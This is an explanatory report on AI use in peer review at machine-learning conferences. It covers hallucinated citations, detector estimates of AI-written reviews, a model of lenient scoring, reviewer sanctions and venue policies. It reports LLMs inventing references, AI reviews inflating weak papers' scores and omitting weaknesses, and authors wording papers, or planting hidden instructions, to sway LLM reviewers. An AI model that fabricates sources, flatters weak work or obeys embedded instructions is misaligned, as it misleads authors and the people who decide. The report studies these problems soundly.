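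In the third case, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) checked the final versions of papers accepted to its 2026 meeting and rejected more than 100 that cited non-existent work. Human reviewers had caught many other such papers earlier.

Whether these were false acceptances depends on the standard. The NeurIPS board said that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). An author may have given an LLM a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the citation. ACL treats any non-existent reference as a breach of its ethics policy, whoever or whatever wrote it. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026) describes a debate over whether conferences should retract such papers or let the authors correct them.

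Both positions have some merit. A garbled citation to a real paper is a clerical error, but a made-up source cited to support a claim is much worse, and the published counts combine the two.

### Who reviewed the papers

None of these reports shows that an AI let the papers through. According to Baumann and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025 prohibited LLMs for core reviewing tasks, although some reviewers may have used them anyway. ACL's statement doesn't describe how the conference's reviewers worked.

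At ICLR 2026, Pangram's detector classed 21% of reviews as fully AI-generated. Papers had about 3.9 reviews each, so if those reviews were spread at random, the share of papers with at least one would be

1 - 0.79^3.9 = 60%.

Most of the 50 papers on GPTZero's list probably had an AI-generated review for this reason alone, so finding one on a particular paper wouldn't show why its references went unchecked. But GPTZero's list and Pangram's labels are public, so in an afternoon anyone could compare the share of AI-generated reviews on the 50 papers with the share on other submissions that had similar scores.

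Missing an invented reference is also weak evidence of leniency, since a reviewer who never looks up references may be harsh about everything else. The tests with planted citation errors showed that LLMs without access to the cited papers are also poor at catching bad references. A program that searches bibliographic databases is better suited to the task than either, but it needs supervision. ICLR's system wrongly flagged references whose titles the authors had translated into English, so at least three people examined each flagged paper before ICLR rejected it.

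The clear case we have of AI reviews changing a verdict comes from an experiment by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues. Nine AI decision-makers read AI-written reviews of a paper that a conference had rejected, and all nine recommended accepting it. When they read the original human reviews instead, most recommended rejecting it. Newsroom America also reports that eight AI reviews combined still left out 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. The rejected paper is one striking example from 1,404 papers, and the conference may have been wrong, but the example shows how AI reviews could lead to a false acceptance if an AI also made the decision.

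### How lenient reviews could let in more weak papers

The larger fear for research integrity is that weak work could make up a growing share of what conferences accept if AI-assisted reviews become common while more weak papers are submitted. At ICLR, such reviews were most generous to the weakest papers, by about 0.4 to 0.5 points.

Conferences are receiving more papers. NeurIPS had 12,343 submissions in 2023 and 21,575 in 2025, according to Goldman. Verma notes that AAAI's submissions roughly doubled in a year, to nearly 29,000. It is less clear that the extra papers are worse. In its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of presenting results, NeurIPS decided to reject 178 submissions (18.4%) for breaking its policy on AI use. It asked for evidence of substantial human involvement in another 123. But an AI-written paper can still be sound, and at ICLR 2026 only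 9% of submissions had more than half AI content, according to Plagiarism Today.

A hypothetical conference shows how the two trends would combine. It receives 3,000 sound papers and 7,000 weak ones, gives each four reviews, and accepts every paper that averages at least 5.5 out of 10. The papers' average scores follow a bell curve centered on 5.5 for sound papers and 4.0 for weak ones, with a standard deviation of 1 point in each group.

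Now suppose that one of the four reviewers uses an LLM and gives weak papers 0.4 points more than before. A weak paper's average rises by

0.4 / 4 = 0.1 points,

so the only papers affected are weak ones that would have averaged between 5.4 and 5.5. The table shows the result, and what happens if the number of weak submissions doubles.

| Weak papers submitted | Extra points in one review of four | Weak papers accepted | Sound papers accepted | Weak share of accepted papers |
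|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 0 | 468 | 1,500 | 24% |
| 7,000 | 0.4 | 565 | 1,500 | 27% |
| 14,000 | 0 | 935 | 1,500 | 38% |
| 14,000 | 0.4 | 1,131 | 1,500 | 43% |

The lenient review accepts about 100 more weak papers, or about 200 if weak submissions have doubled. But the increase in weak submissions does far more damage than the leniency, and would do so even if every reviewer were human. A conference concerned about the quality of its papers should probably focus first on how well its reviewers tell weak papers from sound ones.

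The threshold in this example stays fixed. If the conference instead accepts a fixed number of papers, it has to raise the threshold slightly when scores rise. With 7,000 weak submissions, about 50 sound papers would then lose their places to weak ones.

Area chairs can correct all of this. NeurIPS (2026) tells them in its handbook not to focus too much on the scores, to judge the quality of each review, and to know the papers well enough to argue about them. They can overrule reviewers who all agree if they justify the decision as thoroughly as a full review would. An area chair who notices that the most generous review is also the vaguest can give it less weight.

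A mechanical correction, such as subtracting 0.4 points from every AI-assisted review, would work less well because it would also lower the scores of sound papers, which the LLM had not inflated. The area chair couldn't limit the correction to weak papers without knowing in advance which ones they are.

Nobody has measured whether the share of weak papers is rising. The ICML trial found no increase in acceptances when reviewers could use LLMs. ICLR's chairs say the relation between reviewers' opinions and acceptance in 2026 was similar to that in earlier years, but this can't rule out a shift as small as the one in the example.

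### Punishing reviewers

ICML's response was the most severe. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), written by the chairs of ICML 2026, reports that 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs did so anyway, in 795 reviews (about 1% of the total). ICML caught them by marking the submissions. Of these reviewers, 398 were "reciprocal reviewers", authors who must review in return for submitting a paper. ICML rejected the 497 papers tied to them, about 2% of all submissions. It also deleted the 795 reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool for using an LLM in more than half of their reviews.

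The chairs stress that they were not judging the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. The sanctions were for breaking an agreement, so they are not evidence of whether the reviews were lenient. They also addressed only a small part of the problem, since more than a fifth of the surveyed reviewers under the ban admitted to using an LLM. Because of the sanctions, co-authors who had done nothing wrong could lose a paper, and area chairs had to find replacement reviewers.

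In November 2025, the organizers of ICLR 2026 announced that reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected, whether or not an LLM had written the text. They asked authors to report such reviews confidentially, with evidence.

This seems fairer to a reviewer who used an LLM carefully, but complaints will reveal overly strict AI reviews far more often than lenient ones. Authors have every reason to report an AI-written review that makes false claims against their paper, and hardly any reason to report one that makes false claims in its favor. The detector warnings that ICLR sent to area chairs partly made up for this bias.

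### What the rules allow

The main conferences now differ more in how much help they allow reviewers than in who should judge a paper.

| Conference | What reviewers may do with an LLM | May an AI give the score? |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR, current rule | Limited help with writing, which they must disclose | Not mentioned, but reviewers must file their own unaided assessment |
| ICML 2026 | Nothing, or understanding papers and polishing text, depending on the policy | No, under either policy |
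| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Use NeurIPS's own LLM, on certain papers only | Not mentioned; the reviewer submits the score |
| NeurIPS 2026, datasets track | Nothing | No |
| AAAI-27 | Improve the wording | No, and the official AI review has no rating |

ICLR goes furthest in trying to separate the reviewer's opinion from the LLM's. It asks reviewers for an assessment written without AI, which goes to the senior chairs, not to the authors. Using AI to write this assessment counts as misrepresentation, and so does a substantial mismatch between it and the final review. The penalties include rejection of all the reviewer's own papers. If the form also recorded a score before any use of an LLM, ICLR could directly measure how much LLMs change reviewers' scores across thousands of reviews, with almost no extra work.

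The NeurIPS datasets track explicitly bans all use of LLMs by reviewers, partly to protect the confidentiality of submissions. The main track makes an exception for the experiment with its own LLM. In the main track's handbook, NeurIPS warns reviewers who take part that authors may have worded their papers to get a favorable review from an LLM. NeurIPS forbids hidden instructions to the model but calls this kind of rewording a "gray zone".

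AAAI is the only one of these conferences that supplies a complete AI review of each paper. For its 2027 meeting, AAAI will show the AI review to human reviewers only after they have submitted their own, a sensible precaution that stops it from influencing their first scores. An LLM will also summarise the reviewers' discussions for the senior committee members who recommend decisions. A summary that softens an objection might make a decision more lenient, even if no AI recommended acceptance. AAAI lets human reviewers use tools to improve a review's wording but not to generate its content.

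Journals are stricter, at least in medicine. Fichtl and colleagues collected the rules of 63 AI conferences and 48 leading medical journals in May 2026.

| Rule for reviewers | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| AI prohibited | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| Some uses allowed | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
| No policy | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |
| Venue runs its own AI reviewing | 1 (AAAI) | 1 (*IEEE Transactions on Medical Imaging*) |

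Of the 18 journals that allow some uses, 15 forbid reviewers to upload the manuscript. Without the manuscript, an LLM can polish a review but can hardly score the work, so these rules nearly ban using AI to judge papers. Publishers usually justify restricting AI by citing the risk to confidentiality and the need for reviewers to be accountable for their reviews. Neither reason concerns leniency, so a perfectly calibrated AI reviewer would face the same objections.

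In June 2023 the US National Institutes of Health barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques of them, mainly to protect confidentiality.

### The dispute over adoption

Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not produce reviews. They say any automated reviewing must preserve the variety of opinion that several experts bring to a paper, and must not let authors raise their scores without improving the science. By their measurements, current systems fail both conditions. They compare AI reviewing to other automated decisions that proved harmful after institutions adopted them, and point out that one acceptance at a top conference can change a career. They also cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews.

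The organisers of the AAAI pilot, Biswas and colleagues, see AI reviews as a useful addition to human ones, and AAAI is repeating the pilot for 2027 with changes based on what it learned. King and Worthington are more enthusiastic. They think AI reviews that are better than those of well-paid experts could speed up publishing and improve papers, though they expect "concerning downsides". They did not measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers, or what would happen if many journals switched to AI reviews at once.

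These positions differ mainly over timing. AAAI gave AI reviews to nearly 23,000 papers and studied the effects as it went, while Baumann and colleagues want the evidence first. They take the AAAI results as support for their view, because participants treated the AI reviews as a complement to human ones. They also want researchers to test specific tools on specific tasks, and the NeurIPS experiment will do that under Joydeep Biswas, its principal investigator, who also led the AAAI report.

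The AAAI approach seems reasonable as long as the AI gives no score and people make the decisions. An author could still reword a paper so that an AI overlooks its faults, but human reviewers would also have to miss them. The condition about gaming applies most clearly to AI scores, so the case for waiting is much stronger where an AI's rating would count towards acceptance.

Several of the disagreements are about facts that experiments could settle. One is whether AI reviews make human reviewers more lenient, which the NeurIPS experiment may help answer. Another is whether the similarity among AI reviews leads to worse decisions. Baumann and colleagues show that AI reviews resemble each other, but a conference might lose little if each paper also had three independent human reviews. A third is whether rewording a paper for an LLM helps its authors at a real conference, where people read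 the paper too.

Better evidence won't settle the disagreements about accountability. Even if an AI made fewer mistakes than people, authors could still want a person to be accountable for the decision, or object to a conference giving their unpublished work to an LLM. Many authors at ICML 2026 insisted on the ban.

AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) answers the question of who is responsible for a wrong or harmful AI review by saying that people make all the decisions. ICML and ICLR likewise hold reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews, however they wrote them. These policies give an author little help when an AI's mistake has influenced the person deciding.

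AAAI's own process has a gap of this kind, because only authors whose papers reach the second round can respond to the reviews. A senior committee member can reject a paper after the first round, using the reviews and the human ratings, and the authors then see the AI review along with the human ones. If a false criticism in the AI review contributed to the rejection, they could not dispute it before the decision. In that round, an AI reviewer that is too strict could do more harm than a lenient one. AAAI could reduce the risk by letting authors dispute factual errors in the AI review before a first-round rejection becomes final.
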